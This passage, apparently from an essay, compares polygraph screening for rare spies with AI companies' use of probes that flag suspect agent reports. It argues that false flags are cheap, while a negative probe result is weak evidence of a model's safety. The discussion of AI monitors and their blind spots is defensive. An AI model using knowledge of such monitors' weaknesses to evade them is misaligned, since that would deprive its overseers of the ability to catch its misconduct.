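The objection is stronger for rare threats, because no feasible test can show how many real attackers a detector would catch, and requiring that proof would mean never using one. But an airport can search luggage and a laboratory can restrict access to secrets without judging anyone's intentions, and money spent on an unproven detector can't be spent on these measures. A detector can also do harm by making officials careless. The council found that security officials widely believe passing a polygraph clears a person of suspicion, although they learn little from a pass when spies are rare.

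AI companies can adopt imperfect detectors more freely. If a probe wrongly flags an agent's report, an engineer loses a few minutes checking the log, so the company can use the probe while researchers are still measuring its error rates. The company would need much stronger evidence before treating a negative result from the probe as a reason to release a model.
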